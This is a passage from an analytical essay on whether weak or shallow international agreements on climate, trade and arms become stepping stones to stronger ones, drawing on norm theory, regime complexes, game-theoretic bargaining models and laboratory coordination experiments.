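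Downs would often prefer to start with a small, strict and well-enforced agreement among willing states, then admit others when they are ready. He and his colleagues found some support for this in data on environmental treaties. The choice depends on whether the strict agreement would gain members faster than the broad one would become more demanding. Downs acknowledges that it also depends on whether the willing states can achieve much by themselves. Countries that clear their own fields of land mines benefit even if Russia and China keep theirs. But a ban on anti-missile research among developing countries, one of his examples, would achieve almost nothing. When the danger comes from two or three powerful states, a strict treaty without them may be useless, and the only treaty worth having may be a weak one that they join.

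Incrementalists have two further replies. Protocols bind only the states that ratify them, so willing members can go ahead without the others if the convention's voting rules let them adopt a text. This is hard in the UN climate process, which works by consensus. Incrementalists can also accept that economic interests matter more than discussion. Downs mentions that as trade grows, exporting firms gain political weight relative to firms that fear imports, and governments become more sympathetic to cutting barriers further. A modest trade agreement could therefore create a lobby for a stronger one even if no diplomat changes their mind.

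The Paris Agreement is a large test of the incrementalist view. Kustova, Dietz and colleagues (2025), in *The Paris Agreement Turns 10*, describe it as built on the premise that procedure, openness and gentle peer pressure would lead to deeper cooperation. They find that after ten years most of the institutions are working, but gaps in ambition, fairness and results persist. The incrementalist case depends on governments becoming willing to do more once they have these institutions, and the record on that is much weaker than the record on setting them up.

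### Holding governments to what they signed

A weak text might also change governments from outside, by changing what other people expect of them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard description of how this happens. It divides the life of a norm, a shared standard of proper conduct, into three stages.

In the emergence stage, a few committed people try to persuade governments to adopt a new norm, often using an existing organisation such as the United Nations as a platform. The first governments to adopt it do so mainly for domestic reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that the norm reaches a tipping point when roughly a third of all states have adopted it. In the cascade stage that follows, more governments adopt the norm because others expect it of them and they want approval, even if nobody at home is demanding it. In the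 last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and officials follow it out of habit.

A weak agreement could help at the start of this process because campaigners can point out that a government has already signed up to a principle, and no longer have to persuade it that the principle is right. The Helsinki Final Act is the best-known case. In 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and other Soviet dissidents formed a group in Moscow to record how their government was breaking its promises on human rights. The next year Czechoslovak dissidents cited the same text in their manifesto, Charter 77. The Soviet authorities sent Orlov to a labour camp, so the promises didn't protect the people who relied on them, but they gave foreign governments and journalists a reason to treat his imprisonment as a broken commitment rather than a purely Soviet affair.

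Soft commitments can have more direct effects where courts are independent. In 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order for the state to cut emissions by at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied on human rights law, but they took the figure partly from what governments had repeatedly accepted at climate conferences without legal obligation. Rowan (2025), in *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, observes that courts and activists have often treated countries' Paris pledges as binding too, although they are not binding under international law.

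The bans on land mines and cluster munitions show how quickly a cascade can happen. Most governments soon adopted both, although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. Margarita Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can even help a new norm spread when campaigners and leading states are actively promoting it. These cases support Finnemore and Sikkink's description of how norms spread, but they offer much less support for the idea that weak first agreements grow stronger. The 1997 treaty banning land mines was strict from the beginning. A weaker agreement on mines was already in force, but the governments that wanted a ban negotiated a separate treaty rather than waiting for that agreement to improve.

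The main danger for a soft text is that its meaning may settle at what governments already do. A treaty might, for example, require "reasonable" treatment of sewage from twelve countries that each treat about half of theirs. If every government reports that half is reasonable, their engineers and inspectors will learn to work to that figure, and after twenty years few people will remember that it was ever in question. A campaigner who then asks for 90 percent will have to argue against an accepted standard that all twelve governments meet. The norm will have spread and become a habit, as the theory describes, without making the rivers any cleaner.

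Negotiators may even prefer wording that allows this. Downs suspects they often make a text ambiguous on purpose so they can take credit for an agreement they could not otherwise have reached.

The reply is that governments don't always control what their words come to mean. Soviet leaders did not intend the Final Act to serve as a charter for dissidents. But this reply holds only if somebody else can interpret the text, such as a court, an independent committee, or campaigners with an audience abroad. It also helps if the text contains something definite, like the figure the Dutch judges had to work with. A soft agreement with one clear number is probably more useful to campaigners than a longer one full of principles.

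adambrown.info's *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of reading notes on the article, objects to a circular argument about slavery, in which the existence of slavery is the evidence for the belief that is supposed to explain it. The same mistake is easy to make with treaties. If good behaviour is the only evidence that governments have accepted a norm, the norm can't also explain that behaviour.

### Many partial institutions

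Incrementalists and campaigners usually have a single treaty in mind. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, start from the fact that climate change is governed by a "regime complex", a loosely connected set of institutions that each deal with part of the problem, rather than by a single treaty. Rowan (2019), in *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, counted more than 60 climate institutions that states had created outside the UN negotiations.

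Keohane and Victor think replacing this collection of institutions with one comprehensive system is unlikely to succeed. Governments differ widely in how much they are willing and able to do, and the most demanding commitments depend on one another, so a single negotiation easily gets stuck. Separate institutions can move at different speeds. A few countries can link their carbon markets without waiting for a deal on forests, and if they choose a bad rule, they can change it without consulting every other country.

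Keohane and Victor make a modest claim for regime complexes. They compare them with comprehensive systems that governments might really accept, not with an ideal treaty, and they say that a loose arrangement isn't automatically better. They set six standards for one, which are roughly these: its parts should fit together (coherence), it should work (effectiveness), its rules should be clear (determinacy), it should last (sustainability), and the people who run it should answer to others (accountability) and make good use of knowledge (epistemic quality). Even then they saw little reason to expect that emissions would fall fast enough to keep warming below 2°C.

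A collection of small institutions could stay small. In *Making the Paris Process More Effective*, Sabel and Victor (2016) say that most writing about such groups doesn't explain how they avoid getting "stuck at the bottom", and they try to do so. They think governments hold back partly because their interests conflict and partly because they don't know what is feasible. A government that doesn't know whether it can clean up its steel industry at a bearable cost won't promise to, and may prefer deadlock to the risk of failing.

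Sabel and Victor's remedy is experimentalist governance, which treats policies as trials. One of their examples is the clearing of forests to grow palm oil. The participants need to agree only that the problem is urgent, and they set a provisional goal. Firms, local officials and campaign groups then try their own ways of meeting it, on condition that they report the results to a central body. Reviewers compare the results, reject what failed and spread what worked. The participants then tighten, relax or extend the goal and start another round. They can later apply what they have learned to soy and beef. Like incrementalists, Sabel and Victor expect governments to change what they want, but mainly because trials have shown what a policy really costs.

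They think the process needs a threat as well as the central body and the reviews, because goodwill alone won't make it work. The threat, which they call a penalty default, is a harsh sanction, such as exclusion from a valuable market, for those who persistently refuse to share information or use it honestly. By this standard, an agreement with no review and no threat behind it hasn't started the process.

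In their paper, published two months after the Paris conference, Sabel and Victor welcomed the agreement's flexibility but called the pledges "a mess" because countries had followed no common format. They doubted that the UN process, which needs unanimity, could ever produce an effective review. They warned that without good information about which efforts were working, the result could be "chaos and inaction that masquerades as real policy". They wanted the United States, China and the European Union to volunteer their policies for review elsewhere, and governments to experiment with trade measures against countries that did too little.

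*New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) finds that the method tends to appear where governments can't write and enforce comprehensive rules but don't fundamentally disagree, where the issue doesn't touch on high politics, and where campaign groups and other private organisations are active. One of its examples is protecting dolphins from tuna fishing. These conditions seem to exclude most of arms control.

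Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, has a different explanation of how partial efforts grow. In *Catalytic Cooperation*, Hale (2020) argues that on some problems, getting any state to start is a bigger obstacle than free riding. Most theories treat free riding, in which states leave the work to others, as the main obstacle to cooperation. Hale identifies three conditions. Acting must benefit the state that acts as well as everyone else, as when a country that burns less coal gets cleaner air. States must differ in how much they want to act, so that some will go first. Returns must also increase, meaning that each state's action makes action cheaper or more attractive for the next.

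Renewable energy is the main example in *The Paris agreement survived the Trump administration. What happens now?* (Hale, 2020), which recounts how early investment by leaders such as California and Germany lowered prices so far that renewables now compete with fossil fuels in many uses. Countries that would never have paid the original price can now afford the same equipment. Hale thinks the Paris agreement's flexible pledges and five-year rounds suit this kind of problem, and that the agreement adds to the number of leaders by encouraging cities and firms.

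He acknowledges that the agreement cannot coerce countries that lag behind, and he expects industries that depend on fossil fuels to fight harder as the change threatens their existence. The example also doesn't show that a weak agreement produces early movers. California and Germany began investing in renewables long before Paris, so the fall in prices shows only that early movers can help later ones. To credit Paris, one would have to show that governments or firms invested earlier, or invested more, because of it.

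Critics of regime complexes worry that a government can choose the least demanding forum. After President George W. Bush withdrew from Kyoto in 2001, his administration tried to form an Asia-Pacific partnership on climate, which Sabel and Victor count among the early "pretexts or diversions". Even flexibility introduced for good reasons can later serve other purposes. *Rational design in motion* (Thompson 2010), a study of the climate negotiations, found that the flexible terms of 1997 were largely a response to real uncertainty. Later changes gave governments still more flexibility, but selfish concerns about who would pay, and bargaining power, explained these changes better. Governments that want to avoid costs will ask for much the same terms as those that need room to learn.

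Nobody is accountable for total emissions, either. Suppose five groups of countries each halve the emissions from a different industry, and the five industries together produce 20 percent of the world's emissions. The world total falls by only 10 percent, but every group can truthfully report success and none has to explain why the total fell so little.

Defenders reply that somebody could take on coordination. Abbott (2013), in *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, proposes that leading organisations link the separate institutions, support the weaker ones, and encourage new ones where there are gaps. E3G's *Achieving climate cooperation in a fragmented world* (2026) similarly calls on the UN climate process to support coalitions and bilateral partnerships of willing countries. Coordination would help with gaps but do little about forum shopping, because participation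 is voluntary and a coordinator can't make a government leave the easiest group. Sabel and Victor's penalties might, but they depend on powerful states, which are often the ones forum shopping.

### Why similar first steps can end differently

With both Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point and Hale's falling costs, what one state does depends on how many others have already acted. A small invented example shows how a minor difference can then have a large effect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used one like it in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar crowd does not.

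Ten states are deciding whether to join a demanding agreement. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other states that must join before it will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with a threshold of 0 joins first. Because one state has now joined, the state with a threshold of 1 joins too, which brings the total to two and leads the state with a threshold of 2 to join. This continues until all ten have joined.

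If the threshold of 1 changes to 2 and the others stay the same, the first state still joins. But no state will now join after only one other, so the two that need two others both wait, and the agreement ends with a single member.

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. If researchers had interviewed all ten governments beforehand, they would have found the two groups almost equally willing to cooperate. There would be no large difference in leadership, public opinion or the wording of the text, though a historian who later compared the agreement that had ten members with the one that had a single member might look for such a difference. This is a reason not to conclude much about weak agreements from one famous success or failure.

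A weak first agreement could change the outcome in either direction. Suppose the second group has one, and its meetings reassure one of the waiting states enough to lower its threshold from 2 to 1. All ten states then join the demanding agreement. But suppose the first group has one, and signing it satisfies voters in the state with a threshold of 1, so their government waits for two others before doing more. Nine states then stay out of the demanding agreement. Incrementalists expect the reassurance and Gardiner expects the complacency, and in this example either one decides the outcome by changing a single state's threshold by one.

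The effect of a weak agreement also depends on what states wait for others to do. If they wait for others to begin costly measures, ten signatures on a text that requires nothing will not start a chain, because no state is taking such measures yet. The same text could start one if signatures are enough to create social pressure, as they may be in a norm cascade.

The example is much tidier than real politics. If states in it also leave when too few others remain, a single departure can lead nearly all the others to leave. When the state with a threshold of 1 withdraws from the full group of ten, the state that needs nine others has only eight and leaves too, then the state that needs eight leaves, and so on until one member remains. Hale notes that cooperation did not break down after the United States announced its first withdrawal from Paris in 2017, which suggests that most governments'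 pledges didn't depend so closely on how many others took part.

Governments also pay more attention to some countries than to others. Rowan found that countries set stronger climate targets in 2021 when their closest political partners, those with which they shared many international organisations, had set strong ones in 2015. A close partner's pledge may therefore influence many governments more than the number of members does. If so, who joins a first agreement matters as well as how many join.

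### How to tell the explanations apart

All three explanations are consistent with a weak agreement coming first and governments doing more later. They differ in which governments they predict will change, and when.

If incrementalists are right, joining a treaty should make states more willing to accept duties than similar states outside it that read the same science and face the same prices. The best evidence would be a reluctant member that dropped its objections after years of meetings, even though action had become no cheaper and nobody had put new pressure on it. If such members instead keep using their votes to block stronger rules, Downs's objection is correct.

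Under the norm-building explanation, a treaty can change governments that never joined it. The explanation predicts that adoptions will cluster after a tipping point, and that many later adopters will have faced little demand at home. It also predicts that campaigners, judges and foreign ministries will cite the text when they criticise a government. If nobody mentions the treaty outside its own meetings, it isn't working this way, however many states have signed.

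Sabel and Victor's version of the regime complex implies that the same governments will make progress in some areas but not in others. It also implies that they will do better where they submit to real reviews and face a credible penalty, and that participants will sometimes lower a goal when trials show that it can't be met. On this view, a process in which every round officially succeeds and goals only rise would look suspicious.

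If Hale's explanation is right, states will act roughly in the order in which action becomes worthwhile for them, whatever they have signed. A government might leave the treaty but keep building solar farms because they are the cheapest source of power. If the early movers stopped investing before costs had fallen far enough, the countries waiting for lower prices would still not act, even if they all still attended the annual meeting.

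## Formal models of gradual agreement and delay

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of first agreements, in which governments look ahead and expect other governments to do the same. Some of these models favour small steps and others predict delay, because their assumptions differ.

### Steps that nobody can take back

Suppose two hostile countries would be safer if both destroyed weapons that are very hard to rebuild, but each would rather keep its own while the other disarms. If one destroys everything first, the other has no reason to follow, and the first can't punish it by rearming. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model how far such countries can cooperate. Two players choose a level of cooperation in each period and can never lower it afterwards, so a player can only punish cheating by refusing to cooperate further. That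 threat works only while there is further cooperation to withhold, so the players can't move to full cooperation at once.

In one of their examples, each player's benefit in a period equals the other's level of cooperation, and its cost is half the square of its own level. Both do best at level 1, where each gets a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.5. But if they agreed to go straight there, a player that stayed at 0 would get 1 in every period instead of a net 0.5, and the other could do nothing about it. If each player values a benefit next period at 80 percent of the same benefit today, the best path that both will keep to starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.8. A player that skips the first step gets 0.4 in every period at no cost, but the other player then stops increasing its cooperation, so skipping is worth no more than staying on the path.

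Cooperation can keep growing as long as a certain ratio is below the weight that players give to the next period, here 0.8. The ratio is a player's loss from taking a small further step, divided by its gain when the other player takes the same step. In the example, this ratio happens to equal the level of cooperation, so cooperation cannot grow beyond 0.8. In another version of the model, the ratio is the same at every level of cooperation. Players then approach full cooperation if they are patient enough, but never cooperate at all if they are even slightly too impatient.

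Lockwood and Thomas find that cooperation is easier when players can reverse a small part of what they have done. This makes cheating more profitable, because a cheat can cut back as well as stand still, but it also lets the other side cut back in reply. When only a small part is reversible, the second effect is larger.

The model gives good theoretical support for gradual agreements, but only those in which each step is a sacrifice for the player who takes it and both players expect further steps that either could withhold. It doesn't support agreements that require nothing new of their members. Its players go slowly because they can't enforce anything faster, so the model doesn't imply that governments should go slowly when they could go fast.

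Compte and Jehiel (2004), in *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games*, find another reason for caution. In their model, either party can walk away at any time, and each concession improves what the other party would get by walking away. Suppose two countries are dividing the cost of a dam, and an arbitrator will split the difference between their last offers if they fail to agree. A country that concedes a lot at once moves the arbitrator's decision against itself. If walking away also leaves the two jointly worse off than a deal would, both still want to agree, but Compte and Jehiel show that they must concede gradually. The same reasoning applies to countries paying into a joint project if any of them can stop and settle for the smaller project that the money paid so far would buy. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested a related idea in the laboratory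 by slowly raising the contributions required of groups.

### First steps that make the next one easier

In these models the players' costs and aims stay the same, whereas a stepping stone in the stronger sense would change them. Chisik (1998) models trade between countries whose firms respond to a first tariff cut by specialising and building factories suited to the partner country's market. Those investments would lose value in a trade war, so each country has more to lose by cheating than before, and the two can sustain a lower tariff in the next round. This partly answers Downs and his co-authors, who argued that deeper tariff cuts need stronger enforcement, because in Chisik's model the firms' investments provide some of the extra enforcement. But firms invest only if the first cut is large enough to justify building a factory.

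Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, applies a similar idea to domestic politics. He assumes that present politics rules out an immediate solution to global warming, and argues that governments should therefore do what they can now to build the technology and political support for more ambitious cooperation later. They would do this through a series of "small wins" guided by a "big dream" of a comprehensive agreement. A subsidy for heat pumps, for instance, creates installers and manufacturers who will lobby for stricter rules on gas boilers. The gains have to go to people who want the next step. If a first agreement instead pays coal companies to fit filters, the companies may use the money and the cleaner image to defend their plants. Hale's account of falling costs is similar, except that cheaper equipment takes the place of a larger lobby.

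*A well-timed switch from local to global agreements accelerates climate change mitigation* (Karatayev et al., 2020) models countries that can make regional deals, global deals or both. In the model, emission cuts spread faster when countries begin with regional deals and switch to global talks at the right moment than when they use either kind alone or both from the start. Anyone who defends small first steps should therefore be able to say when governments ought to move on from them.

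### How the prospect of later talks changes behaviour now

Many first agreements leave the hard questions to later talks, and governments may prepare for those talks in harmful ways. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model two regions that will negotiate. Before they do, each region makes choices, such as which power stations to build, that affect how much it will cost to cut emissions later.

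The main danger is that a region can gain by making failure worse for others before talks begin. In an invented example, regions A and B each get 40 if talks fail and have 100 to share if they succeed. They split the gain of 20 equally, so each ends up with 50. Before the talks, A could approve coal plants that would commit it to higher emissions if there were no deal. This would lower B's payoff from failure to 30, leave A's at 40, and reduce the total from a deal to 96. The gain from agreeing would then be 26, so A would get 53 and B would get 43. A would be 3 better off, although the two regions together would be 4 worse off.

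Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship. Regions with a lot of bargaining power are tempted to do it because they collect most of the gain from a deal. Weak regions have a different reason to pollute. They expect a deal to leave them little better off than failed talks would, and if talks failed they would emit more, so clean equipment is worth less to them. If each extra tonne of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that commits itself to high emissions also makes other regions' emissions more harmful to those regions, which pushes them to cut.

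Emissions therefore stay higher, even after the deal, than if governments had made a binding deal at the start. The comparison with never negotiating is less clear. Beccherle and Tirole find cases in which postponed talks lead to more pollution than no talks. But in their example of investment in clean equipment, regions invest the same amount whether or not they expect a deal, so a late deal is better than none.

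This is weaker evidence against shallow agreements than it first appears, because the harm comes from expecting a later bargain, and governments facing a grave danger would probably expect one whether or not they had signed anything. The model counts against a shallow agreement if signing it replaced a binding deal or made governments more confident that serious bargaining was coming.

If an ambitious treaty is impossible, Beccherle and Tirole recommend a modest interim agreement that at least limits the pollution permits firms can save up, or buy in advance, for later use. Once firms hold such permits, their government has committed itself to higher emissions. The agreement would leave emissions themselves to later talks, but it would stop governments from making those talks harder.

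The same temptation arises in trade. Chan's *Gradualism in the GATT* studies the rounds of tariff cuts under the main post-war trade agreement, and quotes a former American delegate, John Evans, who said that a tariff has "value as bargaining counter in future rounds". A country that expects more rounds may therefore offer less in the first. This is a problem for designing a ratchet, because announcing later rounds gives governments a reason to hold back concessions.

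### Why states argue longer over terms that will last

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states may take longer to reach an agreement when they expect to deal with one another for a long time. Before they can enforce an agreement, they must settle on its terms, and if the terms will last, it is worth holding out for better ones. Fearon accepts that the agreement is then easier to enforce because each state can punish cheating later, which is why political scientists used to think that such states cooperate more easily.

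In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one and waits for the other to give in. In one of his examples, a state's preferred deal is worth 20 percent more to it than the other deal. If leaders value next year's benefits about 10 percent less than this year's, the average wait is one year in the slowest case the model allows. If they value them only 5 percent less, the average wait by his formula is two years. States that care more about the future therefore take longer to start cooperating. States settle faster if the benefits of cooperation will soon run out.

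A temporary first agreement should therefore be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one. But it loses this advantage if governments expect its terms to set a precedent, because they will then bargain as hard over them as over permanent ones. Governments can also agree quickly because they think nobody will be able to enforce the deal. In that case they have little reason to care what it says, and Fearon expects them to sign vague texts or avoid serious talks. A fast, vague agreement on a dangerous technology could therefore mean that its signatories don't expect anyone to enforce it.

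Fearon's account fits some of the history of trade talks. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made their important concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire. But Fearon acknowledges that his assumption of only two possible deals is very restrictive. When states can choose among many possible deals, bargaining theory does not clearly predict whether caring more about the future causes delay.

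### Treaties designed for the next election

In the models so far, delays arise between governments. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, look at politics within one country and ask why democracies sign so many environmental treaties with no effective enforcement. They call a treaty weak if the next government may or may not honour it. This is different from a shallow treaty, and "breakable" is a clearer word.

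Their model has three stages. First, a government negotiates a treaty that requires its country to cut pollution or face a penalty. Voters then choose between a green party and a brown party, which cares less about the environment. Finally, the winner decides whether to comply or accept the penalty. Suppose the green party puts the cost of complying at 2, the median voter (the one in the middle, who decides the election) puts it at 5, and the brown party puts it at 8. These numbers are invented but follow the model's pattern.

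| Penalty for not complying | Green government | Brown government | Median voter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts the penalty | accepts the penalty | neither |
| 3 | complies | accepts the penalty | brown (a loss of 3 instead of 5) |
| 7 | complies | accepts the penalty | green (a loss of 5 instead of 7) |
| 9 | complies | complies | neither |

Both parties would honour a strong treaty with a penalty of 9, and neither would honour one with a penalty of 1. Because the parties would behave identically in each case, neither treaty would win votes for either of them. A government of either kind can improve its chances of re-election by setting a penalty in between, at which only the green party would comply. A green government sets it just under 8, so that voters want to comply and know that the brown party won't. A brown government sets it just over 2, so that voters would rather accept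 the penalty and know that the green party would comply anyway.

A government signs a breakable treaty if it values staying in office highly enough. It doesn't need to value office as highly if many swing voters pay attention to the policy, or if the opposing party is far from the median voter. Battaglini and Harstad show that a strong treaty is best for the country and its neighbours if the neighbours' gain exceeds the median voter's cost, and that no treaty is best otherwise, but ambitious politicians sign a breakable treaty in both cases.

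Two extensions of the model are relevant to agreements like Paris. In the first, governments also choose the size of the cuts. They promise more than they would if they didn't care about re-election, partly to make up for the chance that a brown government will do less. The wish for re-election can therefore make a treaty both more ambitious on paper and less reliable. In the second, the only penalty for failing to comply is a damaged reputation, and a government can get the breakable treaty it wants by adjusting how much it invests in clean technology. If other countries then increase the damage to reputation, the government invests less, and its country is no more likely to comply.

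Kyoto provides some support for the theory. According to Battaglini and Harstad, the American delegation wanted only to return emissions to 1990 levels until Vice President Al Gore took charge and moved it towards a 7 percent cut, which few expected the Senate to accept. A senior official said Gore, who planned to run for president, expected the issue to win votes. After he lost, the new administration dropped the plan to ratify. But parties that disagree about climate will treat a climate treaty differently regardless of who designed it or why, so the official's remark is better evidence for the theory than the change of policy, and it is one person's view of Gore's motives. The statistics in the 2016 version of the paper are also mixed. The theory predicts that treaties cut emissions less in democracies, but simple comparisons suggested they cut them more. The predicted result appeared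 only after Battaglini and Harstad allowed for lasting differences between countries.

The theory explains how a breakable treaty could take the place of a strong one that governments could have signed. It doesn't cover what happens afterwards, because the model ends when the next government complies or refuses. A breakable treaty might still lead to a stronger one if the green party won several elections in a row.

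### When voluntary pledges do better

Harstad's *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020) compares Paris-style pledges with Kyoto-style talks, in which countries trade concessions. A country that writes its own pledge gives less weight to other countries' interests. If the same countries join both systems, pledges therefore lead to smaller emissions cuts, less investment in renewable energy and lower welfare for everyone.

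The result reverses when countries can choose whether to join. Joining a pledge system is less burdensome, so more countries do it, and their combined cuts can be larger. Suppose strict talks would attract 10 countries that each cut 10 units, while a pledge system would attract 40 that each cut 4. The pledge system would then cut 160 units and the strict talks 100. But if only 20 countries had emissions worth cutting, the pledge system would cut only 80. And if 18 countries were willing to take part in the strict talks, those talks would cut 180. Harstad's condition likewise favours pledges when many countries could usefully join and few would take part whatever the system. He thinks both factors shifted in favour of pledges between the 1990s and the 2010s, as emerging economies grew and several countries declined new targets under Kyoto.

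In his model, modest pledges are also easier to sustain without legal penalties, since a country gains less by breaking a small promise. But he built the model to account for five known differences and similarities between Kyoto and Paris, so its fit with them is not an independent test. Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, compare the two systems in a different model. They find that in a large set of cases, Kyoto-style talks leave some countries better off and none worse off, even though fewer countries take part.

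In Harstad's model, pledges like those under Paris can do better because more countries join. The model gives no reason to expect those countries to accept strict talks later, so his defence of Paris also doesn't support the view that weak agreements are stepping stones to stronger ones. Harstad does find a tradeoff in the length of each round. Long rounds leave countries stuck with old targets after new equipment has made larger cuts worthwhile, but short rounds can reduce the investment that stronger targets depend on, because countries know the others will use their new equipment as a reason to demand more from them next time.

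### Why the models disagree

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what governments can reverse. Lockwood and Thomas assume that cooperation is hard to undo, as when a country has scrapped its missiles or fishing boats, while Beccherle and Tirole assume that pollution is hard to undo because the coal plants are already running. A first agreement of the same depth could lead to a stronger one or take its place, depending on whether firms spend the next ten years building things that a stronger agreement would protect or things that it would close.

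The models also differ over who gains from the first step. In Urpelainen's model, the winners want to go further. In Battaglini and Harstad's, the winner is a politician who benefits as long as the question stays open, since a strong treaty would remove the difference between the political parties. Beccherle and Tirole mention that an industry given pollution permits under the early arrangements could be better able to resist later cuts. A first agreement could create all of these interests at once, and the number of signatories would not show which was the most powerful.

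The third assumption is about what voters understand. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, voters understand everything, and a breakable treaty wins votes only because they know that one party would break it. Gardiner's complaint depends on almost the opposite, that people relax because they mistake a shallow treaty for an adequate one. If voters believed that a breakable treaty was strong, they would expect both parties to honour it and the electoral advantage would disappear, so the two explanations can't both hold for the same voters. None of these models includes the complacency that Gardiner fears.

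### A rule for deciding whether a weak deal is worth having

A simple rule can combine these considerations. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let b be the direct benefit of a weak deal and B the value of an adequate agreement. Let q0 be the chance of getting the adequate agreement in time without the weak deal, and q1 the chance with it. The weak deal is worth having if

b + (q1 − q0)B > 0.

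Suppose b is 2, B is 100 and q0 is 0.30. If the weak deal lowers the chance of an adequate agreement to 0.27, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, and governments would do better without it. If it lowers the chance only to 0.29, the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, and the deal is worth having even though it makes an adequate agreement slightly less likely.

As B grows, b matters less. If B is 100, a fall of two percentage points in the chance of an adequate agreement cancels the weak deal's direct benefit. If B is 10,000, a fall of 0.02 percentage points is enough, and nobody can estimate political chances that finely. When an adequate agreement would prevent a catastrophe, the decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the weak deal makes that agreement more or less likely. The small direct benefit can't settle the case for or against the deal unless the deal has practically no effect on what comes later.

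A deadline can change the answer, because q0 and q1 are the chances of success by a certain date. Suppose that without a weak deal there is a 4 percent chance each year that governments will reach an adequate agreement. With the weak deal, they spend five years setting up its institutions and do nothing more, and after that the chance is 8 percent a year. If the danger arrives in eight years, the chance of an adequate agreement in time is about 28 percent without the weak deal and 22 percent with it. With b at 2 and B at 100, the rule gives about −4. If the danger arrives in twenty years, the chances are about 56 and 71 percent, and the rule gives more than 17. The two chances are equal if the danger arrives in about ten years.

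Governments may also settle sooner as a deadline approaches. In Fearon's model they do so when they have little time left to enjoy the benefits of a deal, so q0 could be higher than past negotiations suggest if all governments believe in the deadline. Five years spent on the institutions of a weak deal would then be a greater loss than the example implies, because governments would have been readier than usual to settle during those years.

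## Experiments on small steps and on support for stronger measures

Experimenters can observe how people respond to a first step, which modellers have to assume. They have studied whether groups that start small end up cooperating more, and whether people who see a weak measure lose interest in a strong one, which is the complacency that Gardiner fears.

### Growing a group slowly

Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used a game in which a group does only as well as its least active member. Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents, and if everyone picks 1, each earns 30. But a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents. Nobody gains by putting in less effort than the rest, so the only reason to pick a low number is fear that another player will.

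That fear is enough to stop large groups from coordinating. In earlier experiments that Weber summarises, both members were picking 7 by the fifth round in 86 percent of pairs, while every group of 14 to 16 people had at least one member picking 1.

Weber tried to build a large group out of a small one that already worked. He started with two students and added others, usually one at a time, until twelve were playing. In nine groups, newcomers could see the earlier results. When these groups reached full size, the lowest effort any player chose was still 7 in three of them, between 3 and 5 in three, and 1 in three. The lowest effort also fell to 1 in all five groups that started with twelve players, and in three groups that grew slowly but whose newcomers could not see the earlier results. With so few groups, the advantage of slow growth falls just short of the usual standard of statistical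 significance.

This supports admitting members slowly, but not starting with a shallow agreement. Weber's pairs were making full effort before anyone joined them, which in treaty terms is a deep agreement with two members and close to what Downs recommends. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, found something similar when players could leave or merge groups. Small groups formed that seemed to set a norm of full effort, and players who doubted it at first eventually accepted it. Most communities in the experiment ended up with large groups that cooperated well.

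Players can also learn to expect effort to fall as their group grows. In one of Weber's sessions, the lowest effort tended to drop by one whenever somebody joined. Several players began to expect this and lowered their own effort in advance. Governments might learn the same lesson if they have watched a treaty lose a provision each time it gained a member.

### Raising the stakes slowly

Economists ran an experiment in Beijing in 2010 that comes closer to the case of a shallow first agreement. They put 256 people, most of them students, into groups of four. In each of twelve rounds, every player had 20 points and could give either a fixed amount, called the stake, or nothing. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone gave nothing, those who had given lost their stake. The three main sets of groups all faced the same high stake from round 7, but reached it in different ways.

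| Stake in rounds 1–6 | Stake in rounds 7–12 | Groups in which all four gave, round 7 | Groups in which all four gave, round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 throughout | 14 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 throughout | 14 | 33% | 33% |
| rising from 2 to 12 | 14 | 67% | 61% |

The groups whose stake rose gradually did much better than those that started high. But the groups that began at 2 and then jumped to 14 are probably the most useful comparison for treaties. About 70 percent of them cooperated while the stake was low. After the jump, more than half of those that had been cooperating failed at once, and the economists couldn't show that the groups that jumped did better than those that had started at 14. Success at an easy task was weak evidence of how a group would handle a hard one, much as Downs and his co-authors argued about compliance with easy treaties.

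Failure was also hard to reverse. After a group failed in one round, its chance of succeeding in the next was always below 20 percent. Governments that attempt a large step too early could therefore fail at that step and also reduce their chances of later success.

The economists' explanation is that each success makes players more confident that the others will give the same amount, or slightly more, next time. They then shuffled everyone into new groups. At first, 86 percent of the players who had worked up gradually to larger amounts were willing to give, compared with 74 percent of the others. The difference disappeared after one round with partners who had learned to expect less. A change of government might have a similar effect, because the new leader has not experienced the successes that made the old one confident.

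The experiment leaves out the hardest part of strengthening a treaty, which is getting governments to agree to each increase. The economists set the schedule, so the stake went up whether or not the players wanted it to. The players also had nothing to gain by cheating. When the other three gave 14 points, the fourth finished the round with 34 points by giving and 20 by holding back.

### When holding back pays

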